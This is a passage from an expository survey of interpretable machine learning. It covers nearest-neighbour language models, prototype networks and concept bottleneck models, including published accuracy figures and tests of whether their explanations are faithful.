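A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, combined such a model with a nearest-neighbour lookup and called the result kNN-LM. They first run the trained model over a collection of text and build a datastore with one entry for every token. Each entry holds the embedding of the preceding text and the token that came next. To predict a new token, the program embeds the text so far, finds the entries with the closest embeddings, and gives each a weight proportional to e^(−d), where d is the squared distance. Adding up the weights of the neighbours that share a next token gives that token's probability, p_kNN. The final prediction is a mixture:

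p = λ·p_kNN + (1 − λ)·p_LM,

where p_LM is the language model's own probability and λ sets how much the neighbours count.

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the program retrieves three neighbours, with d equal to 1, 2 and 3. Their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If "Paris" came next in the first and third, p_kNN for "Paris" is about 0.76. If the language model alone gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40 and λ = 0.25, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.76 + 0.75 × 0.40 ≈ 0.49.

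A user can read the passages behind the 0.76 and see from the sum exactly how much they added. But they supply only 0.19 of the 0.49, or 39%. The other 61% comes from an ordinary language model, which acts like a residual channel. Khandelwal and colleagues also retrieved 1,024 neighbours for each token, far too many to read, although they report that eight were enough to beat the previous best result.

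They measured that result in perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 16 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On Wikipedia articles, the lookup reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training, even though the datastore held only text the model had already seen. A bigger datastore helped more. On another set of articles, a datastore of about 3 billion tokens reduced the perplexity of a model trained on 100 million tokens from 19.59 to 13.73, which was lower than the 15.17 from training the same kind of model on all 3 billion. The datastore can also be changed to suit the subject. Adding one made from books cut a Wikipedia model's perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47.

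The datastore is large because it holds an embedding for every token. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024), 2.2 gigabytes of text produced a 44-gigabyte datastore of 610 million tokens. The program must also search the datastore for every token it predicts.

### Does the lookup make language models better?

kNN-LM's lower perplexity did not lead to better writing. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) reports that three professional editors and teachers preferred the plain model's text 51% of the time and kNN-LM's 49%. The nearest-neighbour lookup improved predictions for only 42% of tokens. Large gains on those tokens lowered overall perplexity, but most predictions got slightly worse.

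Geng and colleagues tested how the lookup affects reasoning in three open models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It often helped with tasks that only require recognising a familiar pattern, such as judging whether a review is positive. It mostly hurt performance on tasks that require combining facts. On school mathematics problems, Llama-2's score fell from 14.83% to 12.05% with a datastore of general text, and to 13.48% with one made from mathematics textbooks. Mistral's score rose by a fraction of a percentage point, which Geng and colleagues attributed to chance.

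An example from Geng and colleagues shows why this happens. The question was which actor starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. The program retrieved passages about actors from *Stargate SG-1* because they resembled part of the question, but no single passage contained both facts. To separate retrieval errors from errors in using the retrieved passages, Geng and colleagues ran a test in which the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy on a set of multi-step questions about Wikipedia rose from 25% to 50%, so better retrieval would help a lot, but half of the answers were wrong even when the correct one had been retrieved.

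Evidence on whether the lookup helps with rare words is mixed. Khandelwal and colleagues thought it was especially useful for rare patterns such as names and facts, but *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) found that the neighbours gave rare tokens lower probabilities than the language model did alone. Entries for rare tokens are thinly spread in embedding space, with entries for other tokens in between, so the search usually misses them. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (Liu and Kim, 2026) found that the lookup helped a model tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the sentences contained rare words. For relative clauses, accuracy rose from 41% to 70% with rare words and from 89% to 95% with common ones. These results are compatible, since a stored sentence with the same structure can help with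 grammar even if it doesn't contain the rare word.

Recent work tries to keep the gains without the datastore. *MLP Memory* (2025) cites the datastore's storage requirements and slow retrieval as reasons to train a second network that imitates the neighbours' probabilities. *Memory Decoder* (2025) and *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) do the same with a small language model. This may be good engineering, but it makes the method less interpretable, because users can no longer read the passages behind a prediction.

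### Radial basis function classifiers

The weight e^(−d) in kNN-LM is a radial basis function, which means its value depends only on the distance from some centre. A radial basis function classifier learns a set of centres, computes a value for each one, and scores each class by adding up these values with learned weights. ProtoPNet's last steps fit this description, with prototypes as the centres and a logarithm in place of the exponential.

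*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024; published in the AAAI proceedings in 2025) shows that this is true of most deep prototype networks. PIP-Net, which has no stored points, is one of the exceptions. The connection helps explain why many of these networks are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When an input is far from every centre, all the values are close to zero, so every class gets nearly the same score and the network's confidence is low.

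If prototype weights can take any size, a prototype that matches poorly can influence the decision more than one that matches well. Saralajew and colleagues show a fish crow that PIP-Net classified as a common raven. The best match was a feather prototype that correctly indicated a crow, but a weaker match to a hooked beak had a larger weight. They conclude that deep prototype networks are at best "partially interpretable", because the similarities come from a backbone that nobody can follow and the weights may then distort them.

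Their own classifier requires each class's weights to be positive and add up to 1. Each weight rewards either the presence or the absence of a component, which is a prototype that all classes share. Suppose a class gives a weight of 0.7 to a hooked beak being present and 0.3 to a red crest being absent. If the network detects the beak with probability 0.9 and the crest with probability 0.2, the score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87. Rymarczyk and colleagues designed ProtoPool to count only features that are present, but this classifier's accuracy on birds fell from 87.8% to 28.6% without the absent ones.

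Limiting the weights makes it possible to prove that small changes to an input cannot change the answer. If someone moves an input by a distance r, its distance to any component changes by at most r. A detection probability of the form e^(−d/σ), where d is now the plain distance and σ sets how quickly the probability falls, can then grow or shrink by a factor of at most e^(r/σ). Take the simple case where only present components count and σ is the same for all of them. If the correct class scores p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the worst outcome is that p₁ shrinks by this factor while p₂ grows by it. The answer therefore stays the same as long as

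r < (σ/2) · ln(p₁/p₂).

With σ = 1 and scores of 0.8 and 0.2, no change smaller than 0.69 can alter the answer. Saralajew and colleagues prove longer versions of this formula for absent components and squared distances.

The guarantee covers inputs that the model already classifies correctly, and it requires the limits on the weights. Its most restrictive condition is that the model must measure distance on the raw input, without a backbone. With a backbone, the proof only establishes how far the embedding can safely move, and a tiny change to the pixels might move it much further. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect deep prototype networks against altered photographs.

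The robustness guarantee is conservative even for simple models. Saralajew and colleagues trained a classifier without a backbone on handwritten digits, using a loss that rewards a larger guaranteed distance. It classified 87.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 62.8% when they attacked it with changes of up to 1.0 in pixel space. The proof covered only 15.2% of the digits for changes of that size. An ordinary radial basis function classifier, with no limits on its weights and no guarantee, classified 92.2% of unaltered digits and 61.9% of attacked digits correctly.

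### What the distance measures

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defends nearest-neighbour models on the grounds that the nearest training cases fully determine the prediction and that the distance shows how much each feature matters. Both claims hold when the distance is computed from named measurements, but only the first holds when it is computed from a learned embedding.

Miftachov and colleagues compared the two kinds of distance on records of diabetes patients, using five neighbours. Accuracy was 68.8% with raw measurements and 75.3% with the learned embedding. Under the embedding, neighbours were much closer together in blood glucose and body mass index, and further apart in insulin and skin thickness. Glucose and body mass index are the main known risk factors, so the change looks sensible, though Miftachov and colleagues say it needs clinical validation.

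An embedding can also measure the wrong kind of similarity for the task. When Liu and Kim retrieved sentences using embeddings that mainly capture word meaning, retrieval mostly failed to improve grammar judgements and often made them worse. The quality of the neighbours can also depend on when training stops. In *GraphNNK* (2026), a neighbour-based classifier generally did worse than an ordinary output layer when both used embeddings from the end of training. Because nearest-neighbour accuracy depends on the embedding, *Less Is More* (2026) uses it to test how good an embedding is.

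However, high accuracy doesn't show what the distance measures. Miftachov and colleagues could compare neighbouring patients on eight named measurements. A chest scan has no such list, so a radiologist could not check in this way whether neighbouring scans show similar lungs or only share the hospital's metal token.

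## How does a concept bottleneck model reach a decision?

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer only from named concepts, which a radiologist can check, whereas a nearest-neighbour model shows the radiologist similar scans without identifying what makes them similar. Researchers had built concept-based models for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues returned to the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which gives a simple way to turn a deep network into a concept bottleneck model.

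An encoder, g, maps the input x to a score for each concept, and a label predictor, f, maps those scores to the answer, f(g(x)). To grade arthritis from knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues took a pretrained image network and resized one layer to output ten numbers, one for each sign radiologists had recorded, such as a bone spur or a narrowed joint space. A small three-layer network turned the ten numbers into a severity grade from 0 to 3. For photographs of 200 bird species, the encoder predicted 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a single layer of weights turned those predictions into a logit for each species.

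Someone has to annotate the training images with their concepts as well as the right answers. After training, the model needs only the image.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

Training uses two losses. The task loss measures the error in the final answer, and the concept loss measures how far the concept scores are from their annotations. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

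- Independent training fits the encoder to the concept annotations and, separately, fits the predictor to the same annotations paired with the right answers. The predictor learns only from true concept values, so it has no practice with the encoder's mistakes.
- Sequential training fits the encoder first and then trains the predictor on the encoder's scores. The predictor can learn to discount a concept that the encoder often gets wrong. In exchange, it has no practice with true values, which are what a user supplies when correcting a concept.
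- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise task loss + λ × concept loss. The encoder can now move a concept's score away from its annotation if this improves the answer. This can raise accuracy, but it also makes room for leakage, especially when λ is small.

| Training | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
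| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The knee error is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual grades. On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On birds, every bottleneck model did worse than the ordinary network, though joint training closed most of the gap. The ordinary network has no concept scores, so Koh and colleagues trained probes to read the concepts from its internal activity. The probes made almost three times as many mistakes as the bottleneck models, which suggests that a network doesn't reliably learn the concepts people use unless it is trained to.

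Concepts can also make a model less dependent on shortcuts like the metal token in the chest X-rays. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, with one type of scene for each species, and then shuffled the pairing for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the jointly trained bottleneck 48.2%. Species with different backgrounds share a concept such as "black wings", so the background does not reliably predict it. But if every species with black wings had appeared against the sky, the encoder could have learned to detect sky instead of black wings.

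### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose a simplified knee model has two concepts and adds up their weighted scores. It gives "bone spur" a score of 0.2, with a weight of 2, and "joint narrowing" a score of 0.9, with a weight of 1.5. The severity score is

0.2 × 2 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.4 + 1.35 = 1.75.

A radiologist looks at the X-ray, sees a clear bone spur, and changes the first score to 1. The model recomputes its output:

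1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2 + 1.35 = 3.35.

The radiologist could have predicted the increase of 1.6 from the weight alone. Users of Koh and colleagues' real knee model can't do this, because its predictor is a small network instead of a weighted sum. The effect of correcting one concept depends on the values of the others, so the user has to rerun the predictor to see it. When Koh and colleagues replaced the network with a weighted sum, corrections reduced the error less, and the researchers could not explain why.

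Intervening on a concept shows how the model uses it, but does not show what role it plays in the disease. For example, swelling might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for "swelling" could still make the predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

To measure how much corrections help, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the values recorded in the dataset. For the knee X-rays, they started with the concepts whose correction had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, they corrected related concepts together, so that one answer about wing colour corrected "red wings", "black wings" and every other wing-colour concept. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several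 groups, partly because they picked the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird.

How well a model responded to corrections depended on how it was trained. Independent training gave the lowest knee error once all ten concepts were correct, although it did slightly worse than the other methods with no corrections. A joint knee model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true concepts, because its concept scores differed too much from the annotations. The bird models were harder to correct because the sequential and joint predictors take each concept's logit as input, and a certain "yes" corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced a "yes" with the 95th percentile of the logits seen in training, and a "no" with the 5th. When they used probabilities instead of logits in a joint model, corrections worked better, but its error without corrections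 rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

These experiments probably overstate how much intervention helps. The corrections came from values recorded in the datasets rather than from a radiologist or birdwatcher at the time, and those values depended partly on the correct answers. For birds, Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give all members of a species the same concept values, so each correction gave the model information about the right species. For knees, radiologists had recorded most of the signs only in patients with arthritis above a certain grade in at least one knee at some visit, and the dataset has zeros for everyone else. A corrected value could therefore give the model information about the grade that a radiologist would not get from looking for a bone spur.

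### When the concepts do not settle the answer

If two knees have the same values for every listed concept, a strict bottleneck must give them the same grade. If their true grades differ because of a sign that is not on the list, at least one of those grades is wrong, however good the encoder is. This problem, called concept incompleteness, limits the model's accuracy.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) states the condition for a complete set of concepts as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, where I(Y; X | C) is the mutual information between the input X and the answer Y given the concepts C. This means that someone who already knows the concepts would learn almost nothing more about the answer by looking at the input.

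An incomplete set of concepts can severely limit a model's accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird models with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3%. Joint training can ease this limit, but only by encoding extra information in the concept scores.

Accuracy can also suffer when the concepts are complete but the predictor is too simple. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them can express the rule. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) reports that a bottleneck with a linear predictor got 51% of such cases right, about the same as guessing.

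### Hybrid models and concept embeddings

The most direct remedy is a hybrid model, which adds a residual channel of unnamed values beside the concepts. This recovers most of the lost accuracy but weakens the guarantee that correcting a concept changes the answer. If the residual channel also carries evidence about bone spurs, that evidence still affects the answer after the radiologist corrects the "bone spur" score. Koh and colleagues warned of this, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections had little effect on the accuracy of their hybrid models.

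Their alternative, the concept embedding model, puts the extra capacity inside each concept. For every concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and uses both to estimate the probability p that the concept is present. It passes on the mixture

p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻.

If c⁺ is (3, 1), c⁻ is (0, 2) and p is 0.1, the mixture is (0.3, 1.9). If a user sees that the concept is present and sets p to 1, the mixture becomes (3, 1). In the bird model, each vector had 16 entries. The predictor joins the mixtures for all concepts into one list and computes a weighted sum of its entries for each class. To prepare the model for such corrections, training replaces each p with its true value a quarter of the time.

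Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared these designs on bird classification and on a face classification task with deliberately incomplete annotations. Each face's class depended on eight yes-or-no attributes, but the models received annotations for only six, so four classes remain possible even when all six are correct.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Faces, 6 of 8 attributes |
|---|---|---|
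| Bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | 67.1% | 24.2% |
| Bottleneck with concept probabilities | 73.0% | 25.1% |
| Hybrid | 70.7% | 30.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 77.1% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary network | 73.4% | 26.8% |

Concept embeddings gave the highest accuracy on both tasks, and the models responded well to corrections. However, two photographs with identical concept values can get different answers, because c⁺ and c⁻ depend on the image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that all information still flows through the concepts, since training supervises every vector. But that supervision only requires each vector to show whether its concept is present, so the vector can also encode other information. The researchers found that the nearest neighbours of a bird's vector for "has white wings" tended to be birds of the same species. The predictor therefore receives a good deal of information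 about the species that is hidden from the user, who sees only a probability for white wings.

Concept embedding models tolerated a few wrong corrections better than ordinary bottlenecks did, perhaps because even the vector for the wrong state contains useful information about the answer.

### Keeping a residual channel responsive

In the 2026 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that hybrid models fail to respond to corrections because of how people train them, and proposes adding a third loss that measures the error in the answer when every concept has its true value. With this loss, even the bird model with 500 unnamed values responded strongly to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts it weighted most heavily for a species were also in the top five of a strict bottleneck. The overlap was 4.5 between two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starting points, and only 2.0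 between the strict model and a hybrid trained without the loss.

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that extra information can be benign and sees no reason to prefer a less accurate model that explains no more. This is a good argument for the usefulness of corrections but a weaker defence of the explanation, because 500 small weights can add up to a large contribution. The strict and hybrid models predicted the concepts about equally well, so the rise from 47.6% to 73.3% must come largely from information that the concept names don't describe.

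*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes a way to measure this dependence. Debot and Marra run the model normally, then again with the residual channel fixed at a value that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. Their score is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same. They found low scores for leading designs trained only for accuracy, and raised them by training with a penalty for disagreement between the two runs. A score can be low even when no concepts are missing, because a linear predictor may use the residual channel to express a rule such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present".

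Even a responsive hybrid normally leaves the residual channel unchanged when a user corrects a concept. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, make it change too. Their model treats the logits of the concepts and the unnamed values as jointly Gaussian, and learns how they vary together. With one concept and one unnamed value, a correction shifts the expected unnamed logit by

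(covariance ÷ variance of the concept's logit) × change in the concept's logit.

If the covariance is 1, the variance is 2 and the correction raises the concept's logit by 4, the unnamed logit rises by 2. The same rule updates related concepts, so correcting a bird's breast colour can also change the colour of its underparts. Marcou and colleagues report that their design is more accurate than competing designs on incomplete tasks and that corrections remain effective. However, a user who changes one named value also changes values that have no names.

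### Fitting concepts to a finished network

The designs so far need concept annotations for the training images, which few datasets have. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this requirement by freezing an existing backbone and adding a concept layer. For each concept, they need about 50 images that show it and 50 that do not, and these can come from another dataset. They embed the images and find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept's vector, c, is perpendicular to that boundary. A new image with embedding e gets the concept score (e · c)/(c · c), so for e = (3, 4) and c = (2, 0) the score is 6/4 = 1.5. A linear predictor, trained with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, then computes the answer from the scores.

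In a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, the concept scores determine the answer, so they are more than a post-hoc explanation, despite the model's name. They explain the new model's decisions, but not those of the network that supplied the backbone. That backbone was trained without the concepts, so it may not separate them cleanly.

The drop in accuracy after conversion depends on the concepts. With eight concepts for skin lesions, the AUC for detecting malignancy fell only from 0.963 to 0.947. On a second collection of skin images, it fell from 0.821 to 0.736, which seems to conflict with Yuksekgonul and colleagues' statement that the model matched the original there. For photographs of 100 kinds of object, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 general visual concepts.

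A residual channel brought the last figure back to 68.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train this channel last, to add information that the concepts miss. They keep the concept weights frozen during this step, so a user can switch the channel off and recover the strict bottleneck.

Users can also edit the weights of the linear predictor, which changes the model for every future input. In one test, all the training photographs of tables also showed a dog, and the test photographs did not. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Over ten such cases, this raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0%. With a residual channel, the gain was 5.8 percentage points instead of 9.3, probably because the channel still carried information about the dog. However, when 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove in a similar test, the gains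 were similar, at 9.4 points with the channel and 9.9 without it.

### Concepts without human annotation

Language and vision-language models can remove even the need for example images. CLIP, which places images and text in the same embedding space, turns the word "stripes" into a vector that can serve as the concept's vector. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 527 concepts from a public database of word relations to raise accuracy on the 100 kinds of object from 52.0% to 60.0%. They found CLIP less reliable for specialised concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" of some melanomas.

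Other versions let a model draw up the list of concepts as well. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Label-Free CBM, which prompts the language model GPT-3 for properties of each class and uses CLIP to link them to a backbone's embeddings. LaBo uses up to 10,000 concepts for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, which gives high accuracy but makes each decision hard to explain. Label-Free CBM limits this problem by making most of its final weights zero.

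Some methods find the concepts first and name them afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and gives each feature the name whose text embedding points in the most similar direction. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also extracts concepts from a trained network, but uses a multimodal language model to name and score them. Concepts found this way are more likely to match distinctions the backbone already makes, but their names are less reliable, because the closest phrase in a vocabulary may still be a poor description.

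All these methods save annotation work, but they make it less certain that a person has checked what each concept refers to. High accuracy cannot replace that check. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that randomly chosen directions in embedding space can serve as "concepts" and still give competitive accuracy. For example, if an embedding contains the numbers a and b, a predictor can recover both from the meaningless scores a + b and a − b, whatever those scores are named.

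Schmalwasser and colleagues also distinguish random labelling errors from systematic ones. A vision-language model's random errors can cancel out over many training images. But if it labels every picture of sky as containing clouds, the concept layer learns to predict clouds even when the sky is clear.

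## Does a prototype explanation show what the network used?

A prototype explanation shows the user a patch of a new photograph beside a patch of a training photograph. Unlike a concept, a prototype has no name that someone can check against the image, so the user must guess why the network matched the two patches. The similarity score is part of the network's computation, but the network calculates it by comparing two embeddings, while the user sees only pixels.

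A user who reads the rectangles as the reason for the score is assuming that the score depends on the pixels inside them, that the patches match because of something a person would notice, and that the prototype stands for the same thing in the next photograph. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, mostly on ProtoPNet and photographs of birds.

### Matches that people cannot see

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if it gives two patches a high similarity exactly when they look alike to a person. They looked for patches that look alike but get a low similarity, and for patches that look different but get a high one.

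To find patches that match for the network but not for a person, they started with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then used gradient descent to adjust the pixels, lowering the similarity there and raising it somewhere else. No colour value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to see. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it originally had with the head. The network still classified the species correctly.

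Hoffmann and colleagues repeated this on 200 photographs and counted an attempt as successful if they could move any of the five best-matching prototypes. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with one backbone and 93.0% with another. Adversarial training reduced these figures to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points, to 56.3% and 58.8%.

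Ordinary networks share this weakness, and accidental noise is unlikely to be so precisely targeted. The second experiment is more worrying because the problem it shows can arise without an attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, which left traces that people barely notice. Something similar could happen if two hospitals stored their scans in different formats.

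Three networks trained on these photographs identified 80% to 82% of the test birds when photographs of the same species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when none were. Without the compression traces, the best-matching prototypes scored much lower, and other prototypes often outscored them. Yet the explanations for compressed photographs looked sound. They showed a part of the bird beside a similar part of a training bird, with a high similarity score, and did not show that compression mattered.

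This shortcut is harder to find than the metal token in the chest X-rays. The volunteers who used Proto-RSet could remove prototypes of coloured squares because the squares were visible in the pictures. The experiment also suggests that anyone who prepares the training images could tamper with a prototype network by planting a cue that people can't see. Users would still see plausible pairs of heads and wings. The stomach example shows that someone who controls only the input can make the explanation absurd without changing the answer.

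Compressing training photographs at random, regardless of species, mostly solved the problem. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs returned to between 76% and 78%, and the similarities became steadier. Hoffmann and colleagues say the remedy reduces accuracy somewhat, but the earlier 80% to 82% was inflated because the network could use compression traces alone to narrow its choice to half the species. Networks trained without any compressed photographs scored between 76% and 80%. The remedy can only be applied if someone suspects that compression is the problem.

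### Whether the rectangle is in the right place

Enlarging the 7-by-7 similarity map to draw the rectangle treats each embedding as though it depended only on the part of the photograph directly beneath it. But each layer of a convolutional backbone computes the values at a position from a small neighbourhood in the layer below. If the neighbourhoods are three positions wide, a position in the first layer depends on a region of the photograph 3 pixels wide, one in the second layer on a region 5 pixels wide, and one in the third on a region 7 pixels wide. Backbones also shrink the grid, and each halving doubles the number of pixels that every later layer adds to the region's width.

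An embedding's receptive field is the area of the image that can affect it. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, calculated that the average receptive field is the entire image in most of the backbones used for prototype networks, and the smallest they found was about 70% of the image. ProtoPNet, by contrast, draws its rectangle around the top 5% of pixels.

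Carmichael and colleagues conclude that existing prototype networks locate their matches in the whole image instead of in parts of the object. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a receptive field includes every pixel that could affect the match, and many of those pixels may have almost no effect.

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much the outside pixels can affect the similarity score. For each test photograph, they drew a rectangle around the top 10% of the best-matching prototype's similarity map, then altered only the pixels outside it, again by gradient descent, to lower the score. In ProtoPNet, the score fell by 23.7% on average, so it depended partly on pixels outside the rectangle. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%.

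The fall in similarity is better evidence than the fall in accuracy. Accuracy could fall even if every rectangle were correct, because the altered area may contain the parts that other prototypes match. Both figures also describe a worst case, because the changes were designed to do damage.

The problem varies a lot between designs. TesNet is a prototype network that scores a patch by projecting its embedding onto the prototype instead of measuring a distance. The same attack reduced similarity in TesNet by only 3.4%. Sacha and colleagues found TesNet no less robust after they removed its special loss terms, so they suspect that the projection makes it robust. Giving ProtoPNet a backbone with a smaller receptive field also limited the fall in similarity, to 7.0%.

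Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested methods for drawing these pictures. They blacked out the pixels each method ranked most important, in steps up to 2% of the image, and recorded the average share of the similarity that remained. If a method finds the pixels that matter, little similarity should remain. They stopped at 2% because networks can behave unpredictably when large areas are blacked out, which is also the concern behind Madsen and colleagues' validity condition.

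For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, deleting the pixels highlighted by the enlarged map left 98% of the similarity, while deleting random pixels left 99%. The map was therefore barely better than random selection at finding the pixels that produced the similarity. It worked much better for a ProtoPNet with the same type of backbone, where 39% remained, compared with 77% for random pixels. That network used photographs cropped to the bird, so a misplaced rectangle was less likely to miss the bird altogether.

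Xu-Darme and colleagues also tried prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which traces the similarity score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs that contributed to it. PRP left 78% of the similarity for ProtoTree and 31% for ProtoPNet, better than the enlarged map in both cases.

A misplaced rectangle can also make a network look worse than it is. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. With the enlarged map, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes showed background, but with PRP only 0.5% did. One prototype that appeared to compare tree branches was also responding to the bird. The ProtoTree in the earlier catbird example may therefore have checked for a green leaf, but the picture of a leaf doesn't establish that it did.

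PRP also fails on some networks. Carmichael and colleagues started from an image of random pixels and restored the real pixels in the order each method ranked them, until the similarity returned to its original value. With a small ResNet backbone, PRP needed 25.4% of the pixels and the enlarged map needed 96.8%. With a larger ResNet, PRP needed all of them and the enlarged map needed 97.8%. Schlinge and colleagues found that PRP matched PIP-Net's behaviour best and was less reliable for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool.

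PRP and the enlarged map are both post-hoc methods. The network reaches the same answer whether or not anyone draws a rectangle. A "this looks like that" explanation therefore combines a score from the network's computation with a picture that someone makes afterwards, and Rudin's objections to saliency maps apply to the picture.

### Whether a prototype keeps its meaning

Even a correctly placed rectangle shows only one match. If a prototype matches a wing in one photograph and a foot in the next, a user who learns its meaning from the first will misread the second.

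Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, tested prototypes on photographs in which people had marked 15 parts of each bird, such as the back, breast and eye. They placed a box 72 pixels wide around each prototype's best match and noted which parts fell inside. They called a prototype consistent if the same part was in the box for at least 80% of the test photographs of its species. They also measured stability, which is how often the box still contained the same parts after they added random noise to the photographs.

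| Network | Consistent prototypes | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5% | 19.8–28.9% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6% | 53.8–60.4% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5% | 55.3–62.7% |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1% | 58.2–67.5% |

The ranges cover five backbones. The scores are low even though the test is fairly generous, since a box of that size covers about a tenth of a 224-pixel photograph and can contain several parts at once. One of ProtoPNet's prototypes for the yellow-billed cuckoo was on the head in 97% of photographs, while the position of another varied between the wing, belly and feet.

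Some of the inconsistency, however, comes from the drawing method, because Huang and colleagues positioned the box using the enlarged map. Carmichael and colleagues scored ten of their own networks twice, changing only whether they located the match with the enlarged map or the receptive field. With the receptive field, the share of consistent prototypes was higher for eight networks, the same for one and lower for one. In one network it rose from 48.1% to 66.9%. Prototypes are probably more consistent than the table suggests, though many are still too inconsistent for a reader to learn what they represent from a single example.

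Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net using 22 measures and four collections of photographs. In the bird photographs, prototypes in all three networks tended to cover several parts of the bird, though PIP-Net did slightly better. Their consistency score is stricter than Huang and colleagues' because it averages over the parts instead of taking the most frequent one. Their networks were also less accurate than the original versions, so the ranking is more informative than the absolute scores.

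PIP-Net's matches were the most stable when Schlinge and colleagues changed the brightness, colour, sharpness and compression of whole photographs. This is expected, because its training rewards giving the same prototype to two altered copies of a patch. But this stability did not make the prototypes easy to understand. In all three networks, Schlinge and colleagues could often guess a prototype's meaning from one photograph, but then found that the closest training patch did not fit the guess.

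In the same study, ProtoPNet's own procedure for deleting background prototypes removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%. But the remaining prototypes overlapped the background about as much as before.

### Repairing the location

One way to make the rectangle more accurate is to train the network to depend on it. Sacha and colleagues pass each training image through the network twice, the second time showing only the area that best matched a randomly chosen prototype. A loss term penalises differences between the two similarity maps, so the network learns to compute the same similarity with and without the surroundings. Sacha and colleagues also use grey or noise to cover random rectangles in half of the training images. The second pass adds about 40% to the training time.

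| Network | Fall in similarity, ordinary training | Fall in similarity, repaired | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
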